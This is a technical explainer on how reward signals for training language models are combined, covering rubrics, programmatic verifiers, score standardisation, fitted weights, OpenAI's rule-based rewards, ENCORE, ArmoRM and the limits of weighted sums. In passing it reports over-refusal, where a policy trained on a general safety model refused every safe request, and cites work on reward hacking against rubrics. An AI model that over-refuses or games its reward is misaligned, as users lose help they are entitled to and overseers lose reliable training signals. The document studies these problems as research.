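HelpSteer uses the same attributes for every prompt. A rubric can list criteria for one prompt only, and an AI judge then marks whether an answer meets each of them. In *Beyond Score Prediction* (2026), which uses rubrics to train a model that grades essays, the score is

$$r(x,y) = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j \, c_j(x,y)}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 otherwise, and $w_j$ is the criterion's weight.

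Suppose a user asks how to get red wine out of a wool jumper. The rubric gives a weight of 3 to warning against hot water, 2 to naming a suitable cleaner, and 1 to staying under 100 words. An answer under 100 words that names a suitable cleaner but omits the warning scores 3 out of 6, or 0.5. A rubric is thus itself a weighted sum, with weights that its writer chose. OpenAI's rule-based rewards also use yes-or-no judgements from an AI judge, but with fitted weights.

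Some rubrics allow partial credit. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training models that write research reports, has the judge score each criterion as a whole number from 0 to 4 before taking the weighted average.

*Autorubric* (2026) trained a small language model on prompts with an average of 7.44 expert-written yes-or-no criteria each. After 25 training steps, the number of answers that met every criterion had risen from 21 to 30 out of 81, and the answers were a third shorter. That checkpoint was the best of ten on the same 81 prompts, so the true gain is probably somewhat smaller.

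### Facts that a program can check

Once someone has written the check, a verifier can judge answers without a human. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) describes two standard kinds. For some mathematics problems, the model has to put its final answer in a box, and a rule compares it with the known result. For programming problems, a compiler and test cases check the code. A learned preference model scores answers to questions with no definite solution, such as requests for creative writing.

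A verifier usually outputs 1 or 0. In NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), a C++ program earns 1 only for full credit on the problem's tests, so one that fails a single test earns the same as one that won't compile. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) points out that a verifier is mathematically a rubric with a single criterion. In practice, though, a programmatic verifier applies its rule the same way every time, while a rubric, as *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes, depends heavily on the quality of the judge.

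A verifier may also miss most of what makes an answer good. If it checks only the final answer, a lucky guess scores the same as a sound proof. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes work that adds rubrics to mathematics training to penalise spurious reasoning steps that a right-or-wrong check would accept.

### What laboratories combine

Current training pipelines use several of these scorers but don't necessarily add their scores together. NVIDIA trains the Nemotron 3.5 models on verifiers and human feedback at the same time, and sends each answer to the scorer for its environment, a set of tasks with its own way of scoring. Tests score C++ programs, and a preference model scores answers in environments without a verifier. No formula weights the two scores against each other.

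The mix of prompts still acts as a hidden weight, as it did in Anthropic's early training, and the effect can be large. NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026) reports stable gains from training on 21 environments together, including mathematics, code, safety and chat, whereas training on a single environment made the model much worse on other benchmarks. When a prompt calls for little reasoning effort, NVIDIA also combines two signals in the answer's score: whether the answer is correct and how many tokens the model used.

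*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) makes a similar division. Rule-based verifiers and test cases score tasks that are easy to check. For the rest, DeepSeek replaced the usual preference model, which outputs a single number, with a judge that writes out its evaluation, guided by rubrics. The policy itself acts as this judge, and DeepSeek trains it both to judge and to answer. DeepSeek also applies a length penalty, set differently for each of three levels of reasoning effort, so brevity and quality compete on the same answer.

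DeepSeek also divides the policy. It trains separate specialist models for domains such as mathematics and programming, then trains one final model to match more than ten of them. If $\pi_{E_i}$ is specialist $i$ and $\pi_\theta$ the final model, training minimises

$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i \, D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{E_i}\big)$$

where $D_{\text{KL}}$ is the KL divergence. The weights $w_i$ typically reflect how important the developers consider each specialist. DeepSeek had previously trained one model on mixed rewards, and the new method replaced that stage completely. This avoids adding a mathematics score to a writing score, but somebody still has to decide how much each domain matters.

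The GLM models from the Chinese company Z.ai use a broader mixture. *GLM-4.5* (2025) lists fixed rules, a trained preference model and a model that writes critiques. *GLM-5* (2026) describes a blend of rule-based functions, outcome reward models and judges that generate an evaluation, with different signals for different domains. According to the paper, Z.ai combines them because rules are precise but cover only what a deterministic rule can express, while generated evaluations are harder to exploit but vary more.

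A system can also both route and add. *AgentOmnia* (2026), a paper on training models for long tasks, sends each attempt to a rule-based check, a rubric or both. DEEPRUBRIC adds up four scores for every report. The rubric score has the largest weight, and the others reward correct format, well-cited claims and enough use of search.

Length terms are common, but they don't always favour short answers. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), the penalty rises linearly from zero at 4,096 tokens to 0.5 at the limit of 8,192. In *Generating Data-Driven Reasoning Rubrics for Domain-Adaptive Reward Modeling* (2026), answers to mathematics problems had shrunk dramatically during training, and the penalty appears to fall on very short ones. Adding it raised the best validation accuracy by 4.7%.

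### What the division makes easier

Narrow questions can help annotators agree. Glaese and colleagues collected 1,078 conversations and had two raters judge each one against every rule, including a general rule against harmful statements. When the researchers combined the verdicts on the specific harm rules into a single verdict on whether the chatbot broke any of them, agreement was 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement on the general rule was 0.37, and the 95% intervals don't overlap.

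The specific rules also led to a better classifier. The researchers measured how often a conversation with a violation got a higher violation score than one without. The rule model ranked them correctly 85% of the time, compared with 77% for a classifier trained only on whether *any* rule was broken. With half the data, the figures were 81% and 69%, so the rule model still did better than the general classifier did with all the data. But the two classifiers had different output layers and training methods, so the division may not explain the whole gap.

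HelpSteer2 suggests that a narrower question is not always clearer. Its annotators agreed much less about coherence than about overall helpfulness. The later filtering favoured agreement on helpfulness, but even before it, agreement was 0.17 for coherence and 0.47 for helpfulness. A rater can check whether a reply contains financial advice, but coherence is a matter of degree, and nearly all the answers were coherent, so there was little difference between them to judge.

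Separate scores also help developers trace errors. Glaese and colleagues measured violations of each rule and found that training had not helped with five of them: stereotypes, microaggressions, insults, medical advice and legal advice. They suspected that these rules had too little data, and that web searches were supplying convincing support for bad answers. They also suspected that the preference data contributed, because many of the people who chose between replies had never worked on the rules and may have unknowingly preferred replies that broke them.

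A developer can replace one part without retraining the others if the parts are separate. Correcting a faulty unit test, for example, leaves the preference model for chat unchanged. Sparrow's rules share one network, so, as with a general model, new data on insults could change the network's verdicts on medical advice.

### Gaps, overlaps and misuse

A sum of specialised models' scores gives no credit for a quality that none of the models measures. To look for gaps, Glaese and colleagues asked crowdworkers to get their model to break only the general rule against harm. At least 19 of 566 conversations contained a harm that none of the specific rules covered, and all of these harms were some form of misinformation or hazardous information. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that rubrics people write before training starts can similarly miss failures that appear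 only as the policy changes.

Some harms don't show up in any single reply. A chatbot can obey the rule against stereotypes in every sentence and still rarely mention a woman when users ask about notable scientists. Sparrow's training made this sort of bias worse. Its score on Winogender, a test of gender stereotypes, rose from 0.06 to 0.10, where 0 means no bias and 1 means every answer fits the stereotype. More rules of the same kind would not help, because the rule model scores one conversation at a time.

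A broad preference score, like the one in Sparrow, can cover some of what narrow scores miss. But people's overall choices already reflect many of the qualities that the narrow scores measure, so those qualities count twice. In HelpSteer2, helpfulness and correctness have almost the same spread and a correlation of 0.94, so adding them with equal weights has almost the same effect as doubling the weight on helpfulness.

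Sparrow's rules overlap too. It has separate rules against insults, identity attacks, and hate or harassment, and a racist insult breaks all three. Dangerous medical advice may break only one, so in a plain average the insult could be penalised about three times as heavily. That ratio may be right, but it comes from how the researchers divided up the rules rather than from a judgement about the two harms.

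Other problems come from using a part where it doesn't belong. Humour can improve a story but spoil a business letter, and in Open Assistant, another public dataset, its correlation with an answer's quality was −0.10. A fixed positive weight on humour would therefore do harm on many prompts. A verifier that looks for a boxed answer will also reject a correct solution that ends in a sentence. AgentOmnia passes an attempt to an AI judge if a check fails to run, but not if the check runs and returns the wrong verdict.

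A specialised model can also work well outside its domain. The HelpSteer2 annotators had no expertise in programming, so Wang and colleagues used simple filters to remove prompts containing code. The largest preference model they trained on the data still scored 93.7% on RewardBench's reasoning category, which includes programming. A developer has to test each model on the prompts where it will be used, because a description of its training data isn't enough to predict how well it will work there.

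### The cost of running several scorers

Sparrow's training involved five models based on a language model with 70 billion parameters. To fit them in memory, the researchers froze the first 64 of its 80 layers and shared them between all five models, with separate copies of only the last 16. Freezing and sharing these layers also limited how far the scorers could specialise.

With rubrics, the cost depends on the number of judgements. In Autorubric's 50-step training run, the judge scored about 12,800 answers on roughly 95,000 criteria in total, for about $12. That is very little, but the policy had only 4 billion parameters and the batches were small. *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) reports a batch size of 8,192. With as many criteria per answer as in Autorubric, a batch of 8,192 answers would need about 61,000 judgements per step. On long tasks, each judgement may also require reading a long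 record of what the model did. AgentOmnia describes this kind of scoring as a primary bottleneck on training speed.

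## Scaling the scores and fitting the weights

The scores of several preference models need a common scale before a developer can add them up, and Bradley-Terry training doesn't supply one. It uses only the differences between scores for answers to the same prompt, so the zero point is arbitrary and can differ from prompt to prompt. A model could score all answers about cooking around 50 and all answers about tax around −20 without fitting the data any worse.

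In a plain weighted sum, these shifts change the scores of all answers to a prompt by the same amount, so the answers' ranking and the ideal policy stay the same. The shifts matter when a developer compares scores across prompts or applies a nonlinear function to the scores.

The data determine the gaps between scores, but those gaps depend on how consistently people judge as well as on how much the answers differ. Suppose 90% of careful judges prefer one answer to another. A model that fits their choices scores the preferred answer $\ln 9$, or about 2.2 points, higher. If careless workers record the opposite verdict one time in five, that answer is preferred in only 74% of the records, and the gap falls to 1.05. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives the Bradley-Terry model from a more general one, with a preference probability of $\sigma(\mu/s)$. If $\mu$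 is the average gap in quality that judges perceive and $s$ is the noise in their perception, the fitted gap is $\mu/s$, so doubling the noise halves it. People may well judge harmlessness less consistently than helpfulness, in which case harmlessness would count for less in the sum without anyone having decided that it should.

The effect on a sum can be drastic. If two scores are independent and have standard deviations $s_1$ and $s_2$, then

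$$\operatorname{Var}(w_1 r_1 + w_2 r_2) = w_1^2 s_1^2 + w_2^2 s_2^2$$

With equal weights, a model whose scores have a standard deviation of 3 contributes 100 times the variance of one whose scores have a standard deviation of 0.3 (9 against 0.09). If the two scores are uncorrelated, their sum has a correlation of 0.995 with the first and only 0.10 with the second. A policy trained on this sum would learn almost nothing from the second model.

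### Standardising

The usual remedy is to subtract each score's mean and divide by its standard deviation $s_k$, so that every score has a spread of 1. The means cancel when we compare two answers to the same prompt, which leaves a sum of the raw scores with weights $w_k/s_k$. Standardising is therefore a choice of weights. It treats one standard deviation of helpfulness as worth the same as one standard deviation of harmlessness, however large those amounts are in the answers the developer used to measure them.

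Dividing scores by their spread can be a poor choice for a quality that hardly varies. In HelpSteer2, nearly all the answers were coherent and annotators agreed little about the small differences, so dividing would magnify differences that are largely noise.

The arbitrary shift for each prompt can also distort the scaling. Suppose a model's scores spread by 0.3 among the answers to any one prompt, but the average score varies by 3 from prompt to prompt. The overall spread is about 3, and dividing by it leaves a spread of only 0.1 among answers to the same prompt. A second model without such shifts, scaled the same way, has a spread of 1 and dominates the sum. Developers can avoid this by measuring the spread among answers to the same prompt. These measurements still go out of date as the policy's answers change, and some training algorithms normalise the scores again.

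### The log-sigmoid transformation

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, proposed bending each score as well as shifting it. They call an answer good on some quality if judges would prefer it to a reference answer. For harmlessness, the reference could be a stock reply such as "I can't answer that". By the Bradley-Terry formula, the probability that an answer is good is $\sigma(r - r^{\text{ref}})$, and they replace the score with the logarithm of that probability:

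$$u_k(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r_k(x,y) - r_k^{\text{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Subtracting the reference score removes the arbitrary shift. The logarithm is used because the ideal policy multiplies the starting model's probabilities by $e^{u/\beta}$. With $u$ defined this way, that factor is the probability that the answer is good, raised to the power $1/\beta$. Adding the transformed scores for several qualities multiplies the probabilities that the answer is good on each one. If the verdicts on a given answer are independent of one another, the product is the probability that the answer is good on every quality.

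Suppose judges would prefer one answer to the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, and a second answer 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. The two answers have the same total raw score, about 4.4 points above the reference's. The products of the two probabilities are 0.81 and 0.45, so the transformed sum favours the balanced answer by a factor of 1.8 when $\beta$ is 1.

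The curve also flattens at the top. If the share of judges who prefer an answer to the reference rises from 99% to 99.9%, its raw score rises by 2.3 points, which makes the answer ten times as likely. With the transformed score, the same change makes the answer only 1% more likely. This seems sensible, because a preference model can hardly distinguish between two answers this good.

This sum has no weights, but the references serve the same purpose. In the earlier example, answer A scored 2.0 for helpfulness and −1.0 for harmlessness, and answer B scored 0.5 and 1.0. With both references at 0, B wins because its product is 0.46 and A's is 0.24. If the developer lowers the harmlessness reference to −3, both answers score well above it, and A wins by 0.78 to 0.61. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues set a fairly high reference for helpfulness, at the 75th percentile of the starting model's answers,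 because a weight of 0.6 on helpfulness had worked best for the plain sum in policy training.

To test the method, they trained two small preference models on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, then used them to train a small version of Google's PaLM 2. An answer counted as a success if it beat the starting model's median on both qualities, according to a larger preference model not used in the training. The transformed sum had a higher success rate than the best plain weighted sum at every distance from the starting model. However, the transformation is designed to increase success on both qualities, so the result doesn't show that people would prefer the answers overall. In a separate test on helpfulness, subtracting the reference without the log-sigmoid made no difference, and applying the log-sigmoid with a fixed reference of 0 made the policy worse.

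### Choosing weights by hand or by search

A developer can pick the weights by hand. Sparrow's developers gave all 23 rules the same weight, and people who write rubrics usually assign the weights as they write them. This takes no extra data, and anyone can read the weights and dispute them. But few people could say whether a point of harmlessness is worth 0.8 or 1.3 points of helpfulness, and the right number changes whenever somebody retrains either model.

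Another option is to try many sets of weights and keep the one that does best on a test. This is easy with two scores. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues tried nine weights for their plain sum, from 0.1 to 0.9. But there are 92,378 combinations with ten scores, if the weights move in steps of 0.1 and add up to one. Some of them will do well on the test by luck, so the winning set's accuracy on that test is an overestimate, which the developer can correct by measuring it again on fresh comparisons. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, criticise earlier multi-attribute models for this, including those trained on the HelpSteer datasets, whose weights they say came from a search on the benchmark itself.

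### Fitting weights to people's choices

Logistic regression replaces the search with a calculation. The developer collects comparisons in which people say which answer they prefer overall, scores both answers with every specialised model, and assumes that

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\sum_{k} w_k \big[r_k(x,A) - r_k(x,B)\big]\Big)$$

Suppose the weights are 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, and answer A leads by 1 point on helpfulness but trails by 1.5 points on harmlessness. The weighted sum is $0.8 - 0.6 = 0.2$, and $\sigma(0.2)$ is 0.55, so the model predicts that 55% of people would choose A. If the person making this comparison chose B, the loss is 0.80. Lowering the helpfulness weight or raising the harmlessness weight would reduce it. Fitting balances these adjustments across all the comparisons.

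This is the Bradley-Terry model again, with the scores fixed and only the weights fitted. It also solves most of the scale problem, because the shifts for each prompt cancel, and if one model's scores were ten times as large, its fitted weight would be a tenth as large. Standardising is still useful if the developer adds a penalty on large weights, because scores with a small spread need large weights, and their weights would otherwise incur most of the penalty.

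A fitted weight depends both on how much people care about a quality and on how accurately the model scores it. In ordinary linear regression, adding noise with the same variance as the true score halves the fitted weight, and logistic regression behaves similarly. A poor detector of dangerous advice will therefore get a low weight even if people care about danger most. The low weight is right for predicting choices, but it would be a mistake to read the weights as a list of human priorities.

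### Why correlated scores make the weights unreliable

When two scores nearly always agree, the data determine the sum of their weights but not how to split it. If one answer leads by $d$ points on both helpfulness and correctness, then weights of 1.0 and 0.2, of 0.6 and 0.6, and of 0.2 and 1.0 all predict a preference of $\sigma(1.2d)$. For two scores with correlation $\rho$, the variance of each fitted weight is roughly $1/(1-\rho^2)$ times what it would be if the scores were uncorrelated. Helpfulness and correctness have a correlation of 0.94 in HelpSteer2. If the differences in score between answers were as strongly correlated, a developer would need more than eight times as many comparisons to estimate the weights as precisely as with uncorrelated scores.

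None of this hurts the predictions as long as new answers resemble the old ones. But a policy in training may produce answers on which the two scores diverge, such as a confident fabrication that scores one point higher on helpfulness and one point lower on correctness than the alternative. The three sets of weights predict that 69%, 50% and 31% of people would prefer the fabrication, and the comparisons used for fitting gave no reason to choose between them.

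### Compositional preference models

In *Compositional Preference Models for Aligning LMs*, Go, Kruszewski and colleagues (2023) fitted weights this way to scores from a language model they had not trained for the purpose. They asked it to rate each answer from 1 to 10 on 13 features, such as whether the answer is factually correct, gives enough detail or takes the user's context into account. They added the answer's length, standardised all 14 scores and used logistic regression to predict which answer people had preferred.

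To test the result, they had each preference model pick the best of 16 answers and asked Claude 2 to compare the pick with a random answer from the same 16. They used two sets of human choices, one from Anthropic and one from Reddit called SHP. The table shows how often Claude preferred the pick. The same 3-billion-parameter model, Flan-T5-XL, does the scoring in the second and third rows.

| Preference model | Anthropic data | SHP |
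|---|---|---|
| 14 weighted scores, rated by GPT-3.5 | 81.0% | 67.2% |
| 14 weighted scores, rated by Flan-T5-XL | 74.2% | 58.0% |
| Standard preference model from Flan-T5-XL | 58.8% | 56.4% |
| Standard preference model with much more training data | 82.9% | 61.9% |

On the Anthropic data, the weighted scores beat the standard model by 15 points with the same base model. But a single helpfulness rating reached 70.7% on its own. Most of the gain therefore came from prompting a language model for a rating instead of training it on a small dataset. Splitting the question into 14 parts added only 3.5 points, about the size of the standard error. On SHP, the 1.6-point lead of the Flan-T5-XL scores is well within the error. A standard model with enough data (last row) did at least as well as the Flan-T5-XL scores on both datasets, so these results don't show that the restricted form is better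 in general.

The small number of weights made the fitted models more stable. Go and colleagues trained pairs of models on separate parts of the data and let one model of each pair pick answers from batches of increasing size. As the batches grew, the two standard models disagreed more about the picks, while the two compositional models stayed close together. About 500 comparisons were enough to produce this stability.

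The individual weights were less stable. With GPT-3.5's ratings, helpfulness had the largest weight, 0.246, and readability had 0.184. With Flan-T5-XL's ratings, helpfulness fell to 0.037 and readability to −0.120, which, taken literally, would mean that people disliked readable answers. The weights for detail and factual accuracy hardly changed. Part of the difference must come from the two raters, which may judge readability by different standards. But the features were also mostly positively correlated, so some drift in the weights is expected.

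*Dataset Featurization* (Bravansky, Kubon and colleagues, 2025) automates the choice of features. A language model proposes yes-or-no features, an algorithm removes near-duplicates, and a second language model keeps the features that best help it reconstruct the original texts. They report that preference models built on these features matched or outperformed those built on the features Go and colleagues wrote by hand. Features that describe a dataset well aren't necessarily the ones people care about, so fitting the weights has to identify which ones matter.

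### OpenAI's rule-based rewards

OpenAI's method fits the weights to a written policy instead of to people's choices. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, started from a preference model trained only on helpfulness and added a weighted sum of judgements about safety:

$$R(x,y) = r_{\text{help}}(x,y) + \sum_{i} w_i\, \phi_i(x,y)$$

Most of the features $\phi_i$ are a language model's estimates of the probability that a statement such as "contains a short apology" or "criticises the user's request" is true of the answer. The others combine these probabilities into classes such as "ideal". Each kind of response that the policy calls for has about 20 features. The kinds are a plain refusal, a sympathetic refusal (for instance, when a user mentions self-harm) and normal help.

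To get a target for the weights, Mu and colleagues had a language model write four answers to each of 6,700 prompts. For a prompt that calls for a refusal, these would be one ideal refusal, two flawed ones and one answer with forbidden content. The policy ranks them, so nobody has to compare them. For every pair in which the policy ranks $y_a$ above $y_b$, the loss is

$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big)$$

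The loss is zero once the better answer leads by at least one point. The helpfulness score has a fixed weight of 1, so the fitting also puts the rule scores on a matching scale. If the helpfulness model scores the forbidden answer 3 points higher than the refusal, the rule weights must be adjusted until the rules score the refusal 4 points higher. Fitting took a couple of minutes on a laptop, and about 300 prompts per category were enough. The only human labels for the rules were on 518 answers, which the researchers used to tune the wording of the questions.

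The table compares policies trained with three different scores. The policies answered 353 prompts, and researchers familiar with the rules judged the answers. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

| Score used in training | Answers without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8% |
| General model trained on helpfulness and human safety judgements | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7% |
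| Helpfulness plus fitted rules | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1% |

The fitted sum gave the best balance, but its lead over helpfulness alone is only 1.3 points, with standard errors of 0.7 to 0.8 on each figure. Its lead over the general model is larger, partly because of a problem with the data. An earlier policy trained with the general model refused every safe request in the internal test, because the human comparisons had too few examples of unnecessary refusals with low ratings. Mu and colleagues added data to fix this, but the retrained policy was still too cautious. The rules avoided the problem because the researchers could request whatever flawed answers they needed.

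The method depends on a capable judge. The largest model got 94% of the statements right, but the smallest got 44%. Somebody must also specify good behaviour in detail beforehand, which is feasible for the style of a refusal but much less so for the quality of a short story. Even with fitted weights, the balance between safety and over-refusal also depended on the ratio of refusal prompts to ordinary ones in policy training.

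### ENCORE and weights without a target

Li, Chen and colleagues set weights without using any choices or rankings. They selected ten safety rules, such as one against discrimination, and had a large language model rate about 70,000 pairs of answers on each rule. For every rule they computed the entropy of its ratings,

$$H_k = -\sum_z p_k(z) \log p_k(z)$$

where $p_k(z)$ is the share of answers that received rating $z$. Entropy is zero if every answer gets the same rating, and highest if all ratings are equally common. Rules with higher entropy were worse at predicting which answer people had preferred. Across the ten rules, the correlation between entropy and accuracy was −0.84 on Anthropic's data and −0.96 on PKU-SafeRLHF, another public dataset.

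ENCORE therefore gives each rule a weight proportional to $e^{-H_k/\tau}$, with $\tau = 2$ by default. For two rules with entropies of 0.5 and 1.5, the weights are 0.62 and 0.38. Li and colleagues used the safety part of RewardBench to compare several ways of combining the scores from one 8-billion-parameter network that has an output for each rule.

| Combination | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| One rule picked at random | 76.4% |
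| Random weights | 84.2% |
| Equal weights | 85.5% |
| Gating network | 86.0% |
| ENCORE | 88.5% |

A standard Bradley-Terry model trained from the same starting point reached 82.7%. Most of ENCORE's lead over equal weights comes from one of the five tasks, where its accuracy was 91.9% and that of equal weights was 79.4%. On the other four, the two differed by at most 2 points. With a different base model, ENCORE again beat equal weights, 83.1% to 77.7%.

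Why this works is less clear than the formula suggests. Li and colleagues argue that evenly spread ratings resemble guessing, and they prove that a rule which doesn't rate the better answer higher gets almost no weight under Bradley-Terry training. But the proof covers only uninformative rules, and a rule with high entropy can be informative. A rule that correctly rated half of all answers safe and half unsafe would have more entropy than one that rated nearly all of them safe. A rule that gave every answer the same rating would have zero entropy, and so get the largest possible weight, but it would contribute nothing to the ranking. The correlation comes from ten rules and two related datasets. Part of the benefit may come from scale, because ratings with low entropy often have a small spread, and a larger weight makes up for that.

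### Weights that change with the prompt

A fixed weight on safety has to serve for a question about explosives and for a question about fractions. ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) presented in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, has a gating network that reads the prompt and sets the weights to suit it. An 8-billion-parameter language model produces 19 scores, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity, and the combined score is

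$$R(x,y) = \sum_{k=1}^{19} g_k(x)\, r'_k(x,y), \qquad g_k(x) \ge 0, \quad \sum_k g_k(x) = 1$$

The gating network, which outputs the weights $g_k$, is small, with three hidden layers. Wang, Xiong and colleagues first trained the scores on rated answers from eight datasets and froze them. They then trained the gating network with the usual Bradley-Terry loss on choices by people and AI judges from ten other datasets.

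The prime in $r'_k$ marks a correction for length. Most of the 19 scores were strongly correlated with verbosity, and because the weights can't be negative, no choice of weights could have cancelled the resulting bias towards long answers. The researchers therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each of the others:

$$r'_k = r_k - \lambda_k\, r_{\text{verbose}}$$

They chose each $\lambda_k$ so that the corrected score was uncorrelated with verbosity on a reference dataset. This removes the correlation on average, including any part that existed because longer answers were better.

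ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for the ordinary Bradley-Terry model whose network it reused. It gained most on hard chat (76.8 against 65.1) and reasoning (97.3 against 86.4), and lost 2.5 points on easy chat. But ArmoRM had also learned from the ratings and choices in all those extra datasets, so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the data from that of the gate. In ENCORE's test, which held the scores fixed, a gating network did only half a point better than equal weights. That test covered only safety, though, and a gate should help most when prompts differ widely.

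### Experts without names

ArmoRM's scores have names because people or AI judges rated answers on each quality. MiCRo (Shen and colleagues, 2025) learns from ordinary choices between two answers instead of such ratings. It trains several scoring functions, called experts, and a router that weights them for each prompt. *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax* (Wang, Mu and colleagues, 2026) examined what such experts learn.

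Each expert is a single linear layer on top of a frozen preference model, and training minimises

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k(x)\, \sigma\big(r_k(x,y_c) - r_k(x,y_r)\big)$$

where $\pi_k(x)$ is the router's weight for expert $k$. This averages the experts' predicted probabilities, not their scores. If two experts with equal weight put the chosen answer ahead by 4 points and behind by 1, averaging their scores would predict an 82% preference, while averaging their probabilities predicts 63%. The aim is to let each expert learn from its own predictions, so that the experts have a chance to become different. When the finished model scores an answer, it does use the weighted average of the scores.

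Wang, Mu and colleagues trained models with five experts on SHP, and grouped its questions into academic, professional, cooking and fiction categories. They also trained a sparse version with three extra loss terms. One pushes the router to use few experts for each prompt, another pushes it to use all the experts about equally often overall, and the third penalises correlation between the experts' scores. In the table, a routing entropy of 1 means every expert gets the same weight. Purity is the share of an expert's 50 most strongly routed prompts that belong to its main category.

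| Model | Accuracy | Routing entropy | Correlation between experts | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single score | 70.7% | – | – | – |
| Ordinary experts | 72.9% | 0.996 | 0.59 | 60.8% |
| MiCRo | 72.6% | 1.000 | 0.53 | 50.3% |
| Sparse experts | 70.2% | 0.157 | 0.01 | 84.8% |

The ordinary experts and MiCRo hardly use their routers. If five linear layers always get a fifth of the weight each, their average is just another linear layer, so these models have almost the same form as the single score. Weights that vary with the prompt therefore can't explain much of their lead of about 2 points, which may come from how they were trained. The sparse version does vary its weights, but it loses that lead, mostly on academic and professional questions, where the router often failed to give the most weight to the best expert.

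The sparse experts are easier to interpret, but they divide up topics rather than values. A high weight on the cooking expert means that the prompt is about food. How the model trades accuracy against brevity in a recipe is still hidden inside the expert, as it would be in a general model. The separation is useful for personalisation, however. When Wang, Mu and colleagues adjusted the router to individual preferences with 50 examples, accuracy rose by 25.8 points with sparse experts and by 9.6 with ordinary ones.

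### A fitted sum is a general preference model

To fit weights by logistic regression or train a gate, a developer needs people or AI judges to say which answer is better overall. General preference models are trained on the same judgements, with the same loss. A sum with fitted weights is therefore a general preference model whose only inputs are its $K$ scores and which can combine them only by adding. Mu and colleagues avoided collecting overall judgements by writing down the ranking they wanted, which amounts to making the overall judgement themselves, in advance and for everyone. ENCORE avoids collecting them by weighting each rule by its apparent reliability, which leaves open how much each rule should matter.

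The restriction reduces the need for overall judgements, but the developer still has to get the separate scores, from ratings for each quality or from calls to a capable AI judge.

| Form | Overall judgements needed | What it can express |
|---|---|---|
| Weights set by hand | None | One exchange rate between qualities for all prompts |
| Log-sigmoid sum | None, but each quality needs a reference | A rate that depends on how good the answer already is on each quality |
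| Fitted fixed weights | Hundreds | One exchange rate for all prompts |
| Gating network | Many more, covering all kinds of prompt | A different rate for each prompt |
| General model | Tens of thousands or more | In principle, any ranking |

Go and colleagues' results fit this pattern. The restricted form did better than the standard model with a small dataset, but the standard model caught up with much more data. More overall judgements can't fix a restricted model if people care about something that none of its scores measure.

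Whichever form a developer chooses, the overall judgements have to include comparisons in which the more helpful answer is also the more harmful one. If the answer that people chose was both more helpful and less harmful in every comparison, any positive weights rank every pair correctly, and the data contain little information about how to trade one quality for the other. A few hundred comparisons in which the two qualities conflict would be more useful for setting the weights than many thousands in which they agree.

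## Alternatives to a weighted sum

However well a developer fits the weights, a weighted sum lets a large enough gain on one quality make up for any loss on another. With weights of 0.6 for helpfulness and 0.4 for harmlessness, an answer that loses 3 points of harmlessness breaks even if it gains 2 points of helpfulness. People often want this kind of trade-off. Most readers would accept a summary that leaves out a minor detail if it is much easier to follow. But they may not want better formatting to make up for a dangerous instruction.

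The effect on training follows from the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty. With a weighted sum as the score, it becomes

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp\Big(\frac{1}{\beta}\sum_{k} w_k\, r_k(x,y)\Big)$$

Each quality therefore multiplies the answer's probability by its own factor, $e^{w_k r_k/\beta}$. A very low harmlessness score makes one factor tiny but never zero, and a high enough helpfulness score can offset it. Only the weighted total matters, so with equal weights the policy treats scores of 2 and 0 the same as scores of 1 and 1.

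### An answer that no weights select

Suppose a user asks how much of a common painkiller is dangerous. Answer A gives exact figures without any caution, answer B refuses, and answer C gives the usual safe dose with a warning. The table shows invented scores on a common scale.

| Answer | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Sum with weights $w$ and $1-w$ | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | $w$ | 0 |
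| B | 0 | 1 | $1-w$ | 0 |
| C | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0.45 |

Either $w$ or $1-w$ is at least 0.5, so A or B always beats C. The same holds for any non-negative weights unless both are zero, in which case all three answers tie. If the developer takes the lower of the two scores instead of adding them, C wins. C also wins here, narrowly, under the log-sigmoid transformation.

The KL penalty makes this result less extreme. With equal weights, $\beta = 0.1$ and a starting model that gives all three answers equally often, the ideal policy for the weighted sum still gives C 23% of the time. With the minimum as the score, it gives C 98% of the time.

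A defender of the weighted sum can point out that a policy that gives A half the time and B half the time averages 0.5 on both qualities, which is higher than C on each. Averages are a fair measure of things that add up across users, such as computing cost. But each user receives one answer, so half get the figures with no caution, half get a refusal, and nobody gets the balanced answer that the average seems to describe. Refusing one user doesn't undo the harm to another. A user who wants A can also keep asking, and has a 97% chance of getting it within five attempts.

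The disagreement comes from the order in which the developer averages and takes the minimum. Averaging the mixture's scores first and then taking the minimum gives 0.5, which is higher than C's score, but taking each answer's minimum first and then averaging gives 0, which is lower.

### What linear weights can reach

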